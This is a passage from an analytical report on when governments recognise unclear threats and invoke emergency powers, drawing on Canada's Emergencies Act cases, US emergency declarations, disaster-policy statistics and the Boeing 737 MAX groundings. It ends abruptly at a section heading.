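In January 2024 a Federal Court judge ruled that the cabinet's decision was unreasonable. The Federal Court of Appeal (2026) agreed, holding that the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe there was a threat to national security or that existing laws were inadequate. It also found that the measures infringed free expression and the right against unreasonable searches.

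*Not Such an Emergency* (2026), a post on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, quotes the appeal judgment at length. Its author had helped one of the challengers' lawyers. The government had argued that blocking critical infrastructure was as dangerous as damaging it and so counted as serious violence against property. The judges thought this reading could cover any protest that blocked a pipeline or a railway. They found little hard evidence of violence against people beyond a cache of guns and ammunition at a crossing in Coutts, Alberta. Much of the government's written explanation was about economic losses or speculation about what might happen next.

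The judges also faulted the government for a gap in its evidence. CSIS had advised that the protests did not threaten national security. The cabinet was not bound by that view, but it needed evidence to support a different conclusion. On the day of the declaration, the country's top civil servant requested another threat assessment. The final advice to the prime minister mentioned that a more detailed assessment would follow separately, but nobody ever wrote it.

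Canadian officials can still act without being sure. In *Mugesera*, a 2005 immigration case, the Supreme Court of Canada held that "reasonable grounds to believe" means more than mere suspicion but less than the balance of probabilities. An official could therefore be under 50% confident and still act lawfully, if compelling and credible information supported the belief. The officials in the last section who had reached 6% after ten weeks of weak signs would probably fail that test, even if the possible loss was large enough to make acting the better choice. They might do better to argue that a 6% chance of catastrophe is itself a serious danger. How far a court would accept this likely depends on the law's wording. The argument seems easier to make where a law covers what an event "threatens" or "may result in", as the UK law and Canada's public welfare provisions do.

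Unlike the courts, the mandatory public inquiry into the 2022 decision concluded in 2023 that the government had met the legal standard, according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). The government says the judges used "20/20 hindsight" when they should have asked whether the cabinet acted reasonably on what it knew when it made the decision. The appeal judges described their task in almost the same terms, so the dispute is about whether they kept to it. The hindsight complaint looks weakest on the threat assessment, which was already missing on 14 February.

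The docket for the Supreme Court of Canada's *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) shows that the court agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the case, with written arguments due as late as May 2027. The final ruling will therefore come more than five years after a decision that the cabinet made in a day. No court stopped the measures while they were in force, so the law will affect the next government that considers using the Act, which will know that it needs a written threat assessment first.

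### Emergencies without a sudden event

The number of emergencies in force in the United States suggests that officials can use emergency powers without a visible crisis. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), a running list from a law and policy institute at New York University, shows at least 45 in force in late June 2026. The Preamble puts the figure at 48 or more. The oldest dates from November 1979, during the Iranian hostage crisis. Most are the legal basis for sanctions on foreign governments, companies or criminals, and many Americans could not name one.

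Presidents declared about seven national emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and the start of 2025, according to a New York Times analysis that The Spokesman-Review (2025) reprinted. Trump declared nine in the first eight months of his second term. One concerned energy supply, and another the "large and persistent" trade deficits that the United States had run for decades.

Elizabeth Goitein, who runs the Brennan Center's work on national security, argues in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that Trump's 2019 border emergency departed from earlier practice. She notes that the few earlier declarations that did not rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act all followed sudden events, such as the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. Trump declared the border emergency when illegal crossings were near a 40-year low and Congress had refused to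 pay for a wall. He said at the time that he "didn't need to do this" but wanted to build the wall faster.

American courts have not settled whether a long-standing condition can be an emergency. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), businesses and states challenged the tariffs that Trump had imposed under the trade and drug-trafficking emergencies. The US Supreme Court majority struck the tariffs down because IEEPA does not include a power to impose them, so it did not need to decide whether a trade deficit is an "unusual and extraordinary threat". Trump renewed the trade-deficit emergency on 24 March, without the tariffs.

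Chief Justice John Roberts addressed emergency laws more generally in a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined. The government had argued that courts should read such laws broadly because Congress wrote them for unforeseen situations. Roberts disagreed, quoting Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote in 1952 that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". This suggests some justices will scrutinise what a president does with a declaration. It is much less clear whether they would review the declaration itself, which the government maintains no court can do.

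A case in Washington state may test the energy emergency more directly. A group of states sued in May 2025, arguing that federal agencies were using the declaration to cut short environmental reviews. As of July 2026, the Oregon Department of Justice's *Energy Emergency Executive Order* page listed the government's motion to dismiss as pending.

These declarations show that visibility is not a legal requirement in the United States, but they are weaker evidence that presidents would act early on an unclear threat. In each disputed case the president already wanted the policy and used the declaration to get around Congress, much as Kingdon's entrepreneurs look for a problem that fits their solution. The government publishes the trade deficit every month, so nobody had to detect it. An official with no favoured policy who sees ambiguous signs of a new danger has much less reason to use the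 same power.

### How much discretion officials should have

The usual argument for discretion is that emergencies move quickly and officials have to decide on partial information. Canada's appeal judges accepted this, and said the decision to use the Act deserves a high degree of deference once the legal conditions are met. The Canadian government goes further, arguing that future cabinets will hesitate in a real crisis if judges apply their own view of what was reasonable.

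*Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, by Berkeley law professors Chachko and Linos, defends a wider scope for emergency powers. Traditional doctrine treats emergency measures as a way to restore life as it was before the crisis. Chachko and Linos think this fits poorly with pandemics, financial crashes and energy shortages, where governments have used emergency powers to make lasting changes and legislatures are often deadlocked. They argue that courts should accept such measures if they expire on a set date, have broad support across party lines, and do not fall hardest on vulnerable groups.

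Chachko and Linos reject the charge that their test would let leaders use emergency powers however they like. Of the three American cases they examined in detail, George W. Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passes the test, while Joe Biden's student-loan forgiveness and Donald Trump's border wall fail. The test would let emergency powers cover more subjects but make any single use harder to justify.

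The consensus requirement would probably cause trouble when a threat is unclear. Politicians of different parties can agree quickly when banks are collapsing, but they are less likely to agree while experts still dispute whether anything is wrong. The requirement would also bring back some of the bargaining that standby powers exist to avoid. But Chachko and Linos propose it for sweeping economic measures, and it need not apply to a measure such as a two-week closure of a water supply.

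Goitein's objection is based mainly on how much power a declaration makes available. The Brennan Center counts 137 provisions of federal law that become available, including powers to take over communications facilities and to freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval. Leaders who want to rule by decree are strongly tempted to exaggerate or invent crises. Goitein defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected crisis that needs immediate action, and sees the powers as a stopgap until Congress has time to act.

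That definition would rule out the trade-deficit emergency, but it could also exclude creeping crises. A contaminant that has been building up for ten years is not sudden, even if scientists discovered it last week. Congress could have acted at any time in those ten years, but it has had only a week to act on the discovery. A workable version of Goitein's test might require that the problem be newly discovered, which would still exclude trade deficits and illegal immigration.

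In a 2025 commentary published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, a lawyer in one of the tariff cases argued that courts should review emergency declarations without deference, on the facts as well as the law. Otherwise, the lawyer argued, words such as "invasion" and "emergency" would lose their meaning, and a government could escape legal limits by lying about the facts. After the tariff ruling, the Cato Institute's *IEEPA tariffs and Supreme Court* made a similar point to conservatives by imagining a future president who bans imports of petrol cars in response to a climate emergency.

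The 2025 commentary answers the expertise argument by claiming that a true emergency takes little expertise to detect, since its "very enormity" makes it obvious. Its examples are Russia's invasion of Ukraine and COVID-19. The invasion fits the claim, but COVID-19, though obvious by late March 2020, was not obvious in early January, when action would have been most useful. If judges expect emergencies to be obvious, officials may learn to wait until they are. The commentary rightly adds that courts can hear expert witnesses in the rare technical case, but experts often disagree while the evidence is thin.

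The critics make the stronger case on abuse, and the American record since 2019 gives them plenty of evidence. Their tests seem less suited to dangers that are real but hard to see. The Canadian judgment offers a way to guard against both problems, because it requires evidence and reasons at the time of the decision but does not require the danger to be visible to the public. Getting one more written assessment before acting in 2022 would have been a modest burden for the cabinet, but a similar requirement could be a heavy burden for officials who have hours to decide and no agency with the relevant expertise.

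### How far the law sets the threshold

The wording of these laws explains little about when governments act. Nearly all of them allow governments to act on a forecast, yet Canada used its Emergencies Act only once in the Act's first 34 years, while American presidents declare emergencies routinely. When COVID-19 reached Britain, ministers used public health law and a new Act of Parliament instead of the Civil Contingencies Act. Some of this difference reflects what the powers do, since freezing a foreign official's bank account is a much smaller step than overriding Parliament. Even so, a government's recognition threshold is usually well above the legal minimum, except where a president wants the power for other reasons.

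Emergency laws mainly set limits on the decision to act. They can exclude some causes altogether, as the Stafford Act's definition of a major disaster does, and they can give the decision to someone who has a reason to ignore the emergency. Where courts review the decision, as in Canada, the law also sets a minimum standard of evidence. Within those limits, the decision depends on judgement and politics. Four judges and a public inquiry considered the same three weeks of protest under Canada's Emergencies Act and disagreed about whether the threshold had been met.

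When a threat is real but unclear, the law more often makes officials cautious than forbids them to act. A county health officer who closes wells on one engineer's calculation is probably within the law, but may have to defend that calculation in court years later. That prospect gives a careful official another reason to avoid a false alarm.

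## Statistical studies of disasters, attention and emergency declarations

Emergency laws leave so much to judgement that governments' past decisions are a better guide to their recognition thresholds than the laws are. Researchers have compared large numbers of events to find out which drew attention, which changed policy, and which led officials to declare an emergency or release emergency money.

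### Which events draw attention

Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and concluded that different types of disaster lead to different kinds of politics. Deaths alone cannot explain the difference, since the grounding of the *Exxon Valdez* killed nobody and still prompted a major law.

In their review of this and later work, DeLeo and colleagues report that an event is consistently more influential when it is sudden or when people claim that nobody could have foreseen it. They explain this with Stone's causal stories, since the officials responsible can blame chance if an event was unforeseeable.

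Most events in Birkland's four fields are hard to miss, such as an oil spill or a building collapse. His comparison therefore shows how attention varies among disasters that everyone noticed. Three Mile Island comes closest to a disaster with invisible harm, but it is a single accident.

DeLeo and colleagues studied diseases, whose harm is less obvious at first. They counted mentions of COVID-19, SARS, bird flu, swine flu and Ebola in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record*, the transcript of speeches in Congress, for each of 103 quarters. They estimated how these counts rose with worldwide cases. An increase of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases, about 1.7 million, was associated with almost 70% more entries in the *Record* and over 300% more newspaper stories.

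These percentages are probably too low. They match the model's raw coefficients, 0.706 and 3.394, but in a standard model of this type a coefficient is a change in the logarithm of the expected count. On that interpretation, entries in the *Record* roughly doubled and newspaper stories increased about thirtyfold, which strengthens the finding that COVID-19 dominated attention.

Congressional attention did not follow the number of people who fell ill. An increase of one standard deviation in bird flu, about eight human cases, was associated with 32% more entries in the *Record*. Swine flu made hundreds of thousands of people ill and had no statistically significant effect on Congress. Members may have been responding to what bird flu could become, since it killed a large share of the people who caught it. That would be some evidence that governments can act on a forecast, though discussing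 a disease is a much smaller step than using an emergency power.

The study is of little use for measuring the recognition lag. Its first quarter of 2020 runs from the earliest reports of the disease to the lockdowns, so it averages weeks of inattention and weeks of alarm into one number. Its search terms would also have missed a January story about a mysterious pneumonia in Wuhan, because WHO did not name the disease COVID-19 until 11 February 2020.

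The paper's chronology is more informative here than its regression. Chinese officials reported a cluster of respiratory infections on 31 December 2019, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention activated its incident-management structure on 7 January. The United States reported its first case on 20 January, but widespread press coverage began only in February and March. Officials therefore knew about the outbreak before most of the public did, so COVID-19 departed from Birkland's definition of a focusing event in this respect too.

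A big crisis may also make it harder for later events to draw attention. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* used Google searches to measure public interest in eighteen hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the pandemic. Interest was significantly lower during and after the pandemic than before it. The paper attributes the decline to an excess of information and misinformation, along with political polarisation.

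Six hurricanes per period is a small sample, and hurricanes differ greatly in strength and in how many people live in their path. The comparison also cannot separate numbness from ordinary competition for attention, because the pandemic was already drawing attention away from hurricanes in 2020. Still, if the decline is real, a disaster that counts as a focusing event in one decade could pass almost unnoticed if a similar disaster happened in the next.

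### Whether disasters change policy

Many scholars expect severe or repeated disasters to push governments into reform. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) tested this across 85 countries in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*. They took data on 10,976 events between 1970 and 2011 from EM-DAT, an international disaster database. To measure policy, they used reports that governments had filed under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a 2005 international agreement on reducing disaster risk. Each government scored its own progress on 22 activities from 1 to 5.

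Nohrstedt and colleagues tested whether the countries with the worst disasters in 2007–2011 improved their policy scores most by 2011–2015. They compared each country's losses with its own long-term average, since a normal year in one country would be exceptional in another. They found a very weak and slightly negative relationship between disasters and policy change. It made little difference whether they measured deaths, people affected, economic losses or the number of events, or whether they calculated the average over ten years or forty.

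Individual countries varied widely. Japan reported no change after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, which caused the Fukushima nuclear accident. Chile, whose economic losses were more than five times its average, reported the second-largest improvement of any country. Swaziland reported the largest, in a period when disasters there had affected fewer people than usual.

The weakest part of the study is its measure of policy. Governments graded themselves, and officials may have interpreted the same question differently. The average score rose by only about 0.2 points, which left little change for disasters to explain. Countries that already had strong programmes had less room to improve, although Nohrstedt and colleagues found that starting scores made no significant difference. The scores also cover only long-term programmes, so a government that evacuated a city within hours but made no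 long-term changes would appear not to have responded.

Voters may be part of the reason disasters lead to so little preparation. Using American data on disasters, government spending and elections, *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* estimates that voters reward the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending. It also estimates that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. A president seeking re-election therefore has more incentive to pay for relief after a disaster than to prepare for one. These estimates concern familiar hazards, for which people know what preparation means, and politicians may expect even less credit for preparing for unfamiliar ones.

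### How much news coverage moves officials

Severe disasters get more news coverage and more relief, so a correlation between coverage and relief cannot show that coverage matters. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, addressed this problem by using factors that affect coverage but are unrelated to need, such as the Olympic Games. The Games take up time on the evening news but do not change the severity of a foreign flood, so if floods during the Olympics receive less American relief, reduced coverage is a likely reason.

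Their data covered 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries from 1968 to 2002. For each, they recorded whether an American television network covered it and whether the government's Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance gave relief. The office can help only after a disaster declaration, usually by the American ambassador in the affected country. This is closer to an emergency power than anything studied in the research on Congress, because one official can decide quickly and without a vote. Until 2002, however, a declaration let the ambassador allocate only up to $25,000, though larger sums could follow.

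Eisensee and Strömberg's other measure of competing news was the number of minutes the networks gave to their top three stories. On the day a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson in 1995, the top three took sixteen and a half minutes of a half-hour broadcast.

About 10% of the disasters made the news and about 20% received relief. A disaster during the Olympics was roughly 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 5 or 6 points less likely to receive relief. To have the same chance of relief, a disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day, and a disaster in the busiest news periods needed about six times as many as one in the quietest.

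These figures measure the effect of a crowded news schedule. The effect of coverage itself on the chance of relief varies by disaster. Averaged over all disasters, it is probably no more than 16 percentage points, because some will receive relief without coverage and many others will not receive it even with coverage. For disasters that make the news only when little else is happening, Eisensee and Strömberg estimate the effect at about 70 points, with a standard error of 25, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 20.

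An ambiguous threat is likely to be a borderline case, since officials could reasonably decide either way. If Eisensee and Strömberg's finding about American television and foreign disasters carries over, public visibility would matter most for the threats that are hardest to see. They note, however, that the media may have less influence on domestic policy, where people have more direct information.

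#### Slow disasters

The networks covered about 30% of earthquakes and volcanic disasters but less than 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. After adjusting for severity, country and date, Eisensee and Strömberg calculated that a food shortage would have to kill 38,920 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. The direction of this result is much more reliable than its size, because the data contained only 38 food shortages and the calculation extrapolates very far from a fitted curve.

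In deciding on disaster relief, American officials evidently used information about need that the news networks mostly ignored. Droughts received American relief in 30% of cases, compared with 21% for earthquakes, though the average drought in the data also killed about twelve times as many people. When the number of people affected rose tenfold, the chance of relief rose by about 10 percentage points, but the chance of coverage rose by only 3.

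Eisensee and Strömberg's study does not establish how coverage changes an official's mind. Viewers may have lobbied politicians, or officials may have wanted good publicity or taken a news story as a sign that the public cared. The Olympics may also have distracted officials directly. Eisensee and Strömberg tested this by leaving out the four summer Games that had caused political controversy, and the effect on relief was just as strong.

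### Electoral motives in American disaster declarations

Politics can affect whether a president declares a disaster, even when the damage is plain. Reeves (2011), in *Political Disaster*, examined presidential disaster declarations from 1981 to 2004 and found that a highly competitive state could expect twice as many as an uncompetitive one. The pattern appeared after the Stafford Act expanded the president's powers in 1988. According to Reason's *Obama's Disaster-Prone Presidency*, Reeves also estimated that voters rewarded declarations with over 1 percent of the vote.

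While his paper was still in progress, Reeves told Harvard Magazine for *The Politics of Disaster* that actual need was the best predictor of a presidential declaration, "bar none". Electoral motives mattered in marginal cases, such as a 1994 deep freeze in Michigan that brought the state less than $6 million in aid. Like Eisensee and Strömberg, Reeves found that factors other than harm have their greatest influence when the harm is moderate.

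Need is difficult to measure independently in this research because the figures often come from officials who may be biased. Farkas and Kim (2025), in *Bureaucracy and Political Bias*, combined FEMA's records with hydrological models, which estimate flooding from physical data. They found a gap of 4 percentage points in FEMA staff's decisions for each standard deviation of difference in a county's political alignment with the president. If that is right, some of the bias enters before a request reaches the president, and a study that relied on FEMA's own assessments would miss it.

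### When governments declare national emergencies

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt (2018) found in *Why do governments call a state of emergency?* that at least 137 countries had a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. Governments whose constitutions made declaring an emergency easier, for instance by requiring fewer people to approve it, declared more emergencies over natural disasters but not over political turmoil.

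Countries that expected frequent disasters may have chosen easy procedures, so the procedures may not be the cause of more declarations. The contrast with turmoil still suggests that procedure matters, since a leader facing a revolt may accept almost any political damage to gain extra powers, while a leader facing a moderate flood will consider how burdensome the procedure is. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020), a separate study of 79 countries, also points to political risk. More terrorist attacks made an emergency more likely, but governments were less likely to declare one in an election year.

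#### The same virus everywhere

COVID-19 gave researchers a rare chance to compare many governments' responses to one threat. In *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19*, Lundgren, Klamberg and colleagues (2020) found that 101 of 180 states had declared an emergency between 1 January and 12 June 2020. In a press release on the German science news service idw, Lundgren compared the total for those months with the total for the decade from 2010 to 2019.

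Very few governments declared an emergency in the weeks after WHO declared COVID-19 an international one on 30 January 2020. Nearly all the declarations came between early March and early April, when some countries had overwhelmed hospitals and others had hardly any cases. Fifty countries declared an emergency before recording a death. Lundgren and colleagues found no significant association between a country's deaths and its decision to declare an emergency.

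Governments were more likely to declare an emergency when more governments in their region had already done so. Latin America had many emergencies and South Asia had almost none. Lundgren and colleagues think governments looked to their neighbours for ideas and for political cover. The analysis adjusted for the date and for each country's own deaths, but neighbours may still have been reacting separately to the same news in the same weeks.

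If governments were copying one another, a hundred declarations provided much less independent evidence about the virus than a hundred separate assessments would have. But copying may have helped countries the virus had not yet reached, by letting them act on other countries' experience. It would work less well for a threat that appeared everywhere at once, or one that the first affected government failed to recognise.

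The type of government mattered even more than the region. Weak democracies were more likely to declare an emergency than strong democracies or dictatorships. Lundgren and colleagues expected this because dictators already have emergency powers and leaders of strong democracies risk more politically by using them. Countries better prepared for pandemics made fewer declarations, but the link was not statistically significant.

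#### What leaders gain from declaring

In *This time is different?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) scored constitutions by how much extra power an emergency gives the executive, such as the power to censor the media or dissolve parliament. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared an emergency over COVID-19, and those that stood to gain more power were significantly more likely to have done so. The difficulty of declaring an emergency had no significant effect in this case.

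They conclude that leaders declared emergencies mainly because of the discretion they gained, and that the severity of the epidemic was "irrelevant". Their results do not support the claim about severity, since more confirmed infections made a declaration significantly more likely in all their models. If they used natural logarithms, a doubling of infections raised the odds of declaring on a given day about as much as an increase of a tenth of the range of their power index.

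The raw shares also fit the theory imperfectly. Among democracies whose leaders had little power to rule by decree, 79% declared an emergency whether the constitution offered large or small additional powers. The expected difference appeared where decree powers were strong, with 60% declaring when the constitution offered large additional powers and 41% when it offered small ones.

Lundgren and colleagues, by contrast, report that using infections instead of deaths did not change their result. The two teams used different controls and periods, so the effect of local severity remains unsettled. Infection counts also depend on testing, and governments that are already worried may test more.

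Declarations are an imperfect measure of action because governments often did much the same things whether or not they declared an emergency. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees and India imposed a strict national lockdown, both without declaring a state of emergency. *Follow my leader*, from the Stockholm School of Economics, reports that four of five standard measures, such as closing schools, spread to about 80% of OECD countries (mostly rich democracies) within two weeks in March.

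A declaration may also have little to do with protecting people. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, identified 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful. Counting every declaration as a recognised danger would therefore overstate how often governments detect real dangers.

### Events that never enter the data

In the solvent example, doctors first suspected a virus. If nobody had tested the water, the town would have recorded only an outbreak of illness, and no list of chemical accidents would have included the leak. A study of how quickly officials respond to chemical accidents would then have left out a case in which they never responded to the leak.

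Each of the main datasets has a version of this problem:

| Study | What put an event in the data | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Birkland | The event belonged to one of four fields with well-known disasters | Harm that stayed private or had no obvious date |
| DeLeo and colleagues | WHO had counted cases of a named disease | The period before anyone identified the disease |
| Eisensee and Strömberg; Nohrstedt and colleagues | EM-DAT listed it because of 10 deaths, 100 people affected, an emergency declaration or an appeal for aid | Harm that nobody counted or reported |
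| Reeves | The president declared a disaster, usually after a governor asked | Damage that a governor overlooked or chose not to raise |
| Bjørnskov and Voigt; Lundgren and colleagues | A government declared an emergency | Threats that governments did not recognise, which look the same as no threat |

This limit can make governments look much more alert than they are. Suppose 100 dangerous problems arise. Officials recognise 40 in time and act on 30 of them. They recognise another 30 too late and never identify the last 30. A researcher who studies only the first 40 will find that officials acted on 75% of them, but they acted on only 30% of all the dangerous problems. Collecting more detail about the 40 would not correct this, because the study would still leave out the other 60.

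The real proportions are unknown. The missing events may be mostly minor, in which case leaving them out does little harm, but the omissions are unlikely to be random. A problem is more likely to enter the data if its harm is visible and its cause is clear. Studies that compare visible and less visible events therefore probably omit the least visible ones, and may understate how much visibility matters.

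The COVID-19 studies avoid part of the problem because the virus threatened every country, including those that declared no emergency. By March 2020, however, governments knew that a new disease existed and what caused it, so the differences between countries reflect how they responded to a threat they had already recognised. If governments had mistaken the pandemic for ordinary influenza, there would have been no wave of declarations to study.

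Officials' incentives also affect what goes into the records. Gasper and Reeves (2010), in *Governors as Opportunists*, argue that governors use their states' electoral importance when they ask the president for disaster declarations, so the requests are already politically selected. Grossman (2024), in *No relief*, argues that leaders of poor countries avoid asking for foreign aid after slow disasters such as droughts, because asking makes them look incompetent. An appeal for aid is one of the criteria that can qualify a disaster for EM-DAT, so this reluctance could keep some slow disasters out of it.

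Even a recorded disaster may look smaller if nobody responded to it. EM-DAT had death tolls for only 3,714 of the 5,212 disasters that Eisensee and Strömberg studied. They warn that relief workers often collect the figures, so whether a death toll was recorded may depend on whether relief arrived.

Researchers can partly avoid these problems by measuring harm without relying on reports. The flood models that Farkas and Kim used, for example, can estimate where water went even if no official visited. Comparing total deaths with the number expected in a normal year can reveal an epidemic that doctors misdiagnosed. Both methods require researchers to know what kind of harm to look for, so they are of little use for new kinds of failure. Evidence about late recognition of those failures has to come from cases in which somebody eventually worked out the cause.

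## Crises whose cause was not recognised at first

When people recognise a problem late, an inquiry often follows and usually records when the first signs appeared, when the harm became visible, what the competing explanations were, what evidence settled the matter and when officials used an emergency power. Threats that officials spot in time seldom get an inquiry. Because the cases below are known largely because something went wrong, they can help explain how recognition fails but cannot be used to estimate how often it does.

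### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX passenger jet entered service in May 2017 with new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It relied on one sensor at a time. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's review (FAA, 2020), if that sensor failed and gave a high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down, stopped when the pilot corrected it with the trim switch, and started again five seconds later.

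#### First signs and first crash

Some of the first signs appeared inside Boeing. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found no evidence that Boeing had shared this result with the FAA. In 2016 a Boeing employee asked what would happen if the sensor were faulty. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately.

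The next signs came on 26 October 2018, when a Lion Air MAX started showing speed and altitude faults on its way from China to Indonesia. Two days later mechanics in Bali replaced the sensor with one that was off by 21 degrees. On the next flight MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew cut the power to the trim motor. They landed safely in Jakarta and reported several faults, but did not mention cutting the power, which had saved the aircraft.

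The following morning, 29 October, another crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. It crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes later, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA's first response was quick. It assessed the risk on 5 November and warned regulators abroad on the 6th. On 7 November, nine days after the crash, it issued an emergency directive telling pilots to use a modified version of an existing procedure for a "runaway stabilizer", a fault in which the control surface on the tail moves without a command.

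The directive did not mention MCAS. An FAA manager had removed the name from the draft, and the agency's head later explained that an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Most MAX pilots learned that the system existed when Boeing described it to airlines on 10 November. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive was clearly insufficient, because a failing MCAS gave pilots quite different cues from a runaway stabilizer.

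#### Competing explanations

The repair, the crew and the software were all possible causes of the crash. Indonesia's preliminary report found that the aircraft had not been airworthy, and an Indonesian investigator told the German broadcaster DW that it was "too early to conclude" whether the anti-stall system had contributed. The FAA's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, briefed the committee's Democratic leaders on 14 February 2019. By their staff's account, he called the crash a "one-off" and blamed it mostly on the pilots.

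These explanations were largely compatible. Indonesia's final report found faults in the sensor repair, the reporting of defects, the crew's response and the design of MCAS. But the explanations implied different remedies, as Stone's causal stories would suggest. Lion Air needed to change if the repair or the crew was mainly at fault, but if the main fault was in the software, several hundred aircraft around the world had the same problem.

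The FAA has given two accounts of what it knew at this stage. Its administrator, Stephen Dickson, told the committee in December 2019 that the agency "really didn't know what the root cause" was. In later written answers, he said that after the crash the FAA knew a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down. The second account fits the November directive much better. By then the FAA knew most of what it needed to about the cause, but not how likely the same failure was to cause another fatal crash.

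#### The FAA's estimate after the first crash

FAA staff estimated the likelihood of further crashes on 3 December 2018, and a review board in Seattle considered the result on 11 December. The staff assumed that one pilot in a hundred would fail to respond correctly to an unwanted MCAS activation. They expected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the fleet's 30-year life if the directive stayed in force but the software was not fixed. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared a fix, which the agency expected by July 2019.

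Committee staff translated the estimate of 15 crashes over 30 years into one fatal crash every two years and called the decision a gamble with public safety. That average overstates the immediate danger, because the estimate covered a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft, and only 387 were flying by March 2019. The estimated rate is about one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. If 400 aircraft flew on average for the seven months until the fix, that would be about 230 aircraft-years, and the chance of another crash in that time would be a little over 2%.

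A 2% chance of killing everyone on an airliner is alarming, but an official could understandably see it as tolerable for a few months. The bigger problem was the assumption that only 1% of pilots would fail to respond correctly. If 10% failed, the chance of another crash before July would be over 20%. Two crews were already known to have faced the malfunction, and one had crashed. Neither had seen the directive, so their record was not a fair test of it, but it gave little support for the 1% assumption.

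The estimate may not have reached the people who could ground the fleet. Bahrami told committee staff that he was unfamiliar with the details, and the FAA would not tell the committee which senior officials had known of them. An international review of the aircraft's certification, quoted by the committee, found that disconnected groups within the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes.

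The November directive may also have made the problem look more settled than it was. The directive was cheap and the FAA issued it quickly, and officials could tell themselves that pilots now knew what to do. Boin and colleagues warn of the same effect in creeping crises.

#### The second crash

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. At 9.50 the next morning, local time, China's aviation regulator told its airlines to stop flying the MAX 8, according to Gandolfo (2019), in *China to Suspend All Boeing 737 Max 8 Flights After Fatal Crashes*. That was about 20 hours after the crash, and the airlines had until 6 pm to comply.

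DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019) reports that China's regulator grounded the planes because the two accidents had "some degree of similarity", as both aircraft were newly delivered and both crashed during take-off. The regulator also cited its policy of zero tolerance for safety hazards. Indonesia grounded its MAX 8s the same day. Thailand's regulator, CAAT (2019), suspended the closely related MAX 9 on 13 March, although it said there was no clear indication of what had caused either crash.

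A false alarm would have been expensive for China, whose airlines had nearly 100 of the aircraft, more than American airlines did. Sito and Lee described Chinese airlines as collectively the model's biggest customers. The regulator may also have had motives other than suspicion. China was in a trade dispute with the United States at the time, and a Chinese state-owned company was developing a competing jet.

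On 11 March the FAA told foreign regulators that outside reports described the crashes as similar, but that it had no data from which to draw conclusions. On the evening of 12 March its acting head, Dan Elwell, said its review had found "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for grounding the aircraft. By then regulators in Australia, Britain, France, Germany and Singapore had also grounded it.

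AP's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023) reports, from an investigation by the Transportation Department's inspector general, that some engineers in the FAA's Seattle office recommended grounding the Max because the accidents looked alike. One drafted an estimate that the risk of another crash was more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allowed, which an FAA official described as a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days. Because detailed flight data was lacking, the engineer never finished the document and managers never reviewed it.

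A rough version of that estimate did not require flight data. The MAX had been in service for 22 months, and the fleet had grown to 387 aircraft. If Boeing had delivered them at a steady rate, the fleet would have flown for about 355 aircraft-years and had two crashes. Another 60 days would add about 64 aircraft-years, and at the same crash rate the chance of at least one more crash would be about 30%. Deliveries had sped up, which would make that chance higher.

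This calculation assumes that the two crashes reflected the aircraft's true risk and were not a coincidence. The FAA was waiting for data to show whether this was true. According to the inspector general's account, quoted in AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*, the FAA waited because the raw tracking data, which arrived on 11 March, was not specific enough to compare with the Lion Air data, and because early information about how the Ethiopian aircraft was set up suggested that MCAS might not have been involved.

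Both obstacles disappeared on 13 March. Analysts had refined the satellite tracking data overnight, and Boeing showed Bahrami the two flight paths superimposed. Investigators at the site had also found a part from the wing flaps in the retracted position, and MCAS worked only with the flaps retracted. Bahrami recommended grounding the fleet to Elwell, who grounded it at 3 pm, about three and a half days after the crash and hours after Canada had acted on similar satellite data. In the following weeks, investigators confirmed that MCAS had pushed the nose down on both flights.

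#### What the FAA was waiting for

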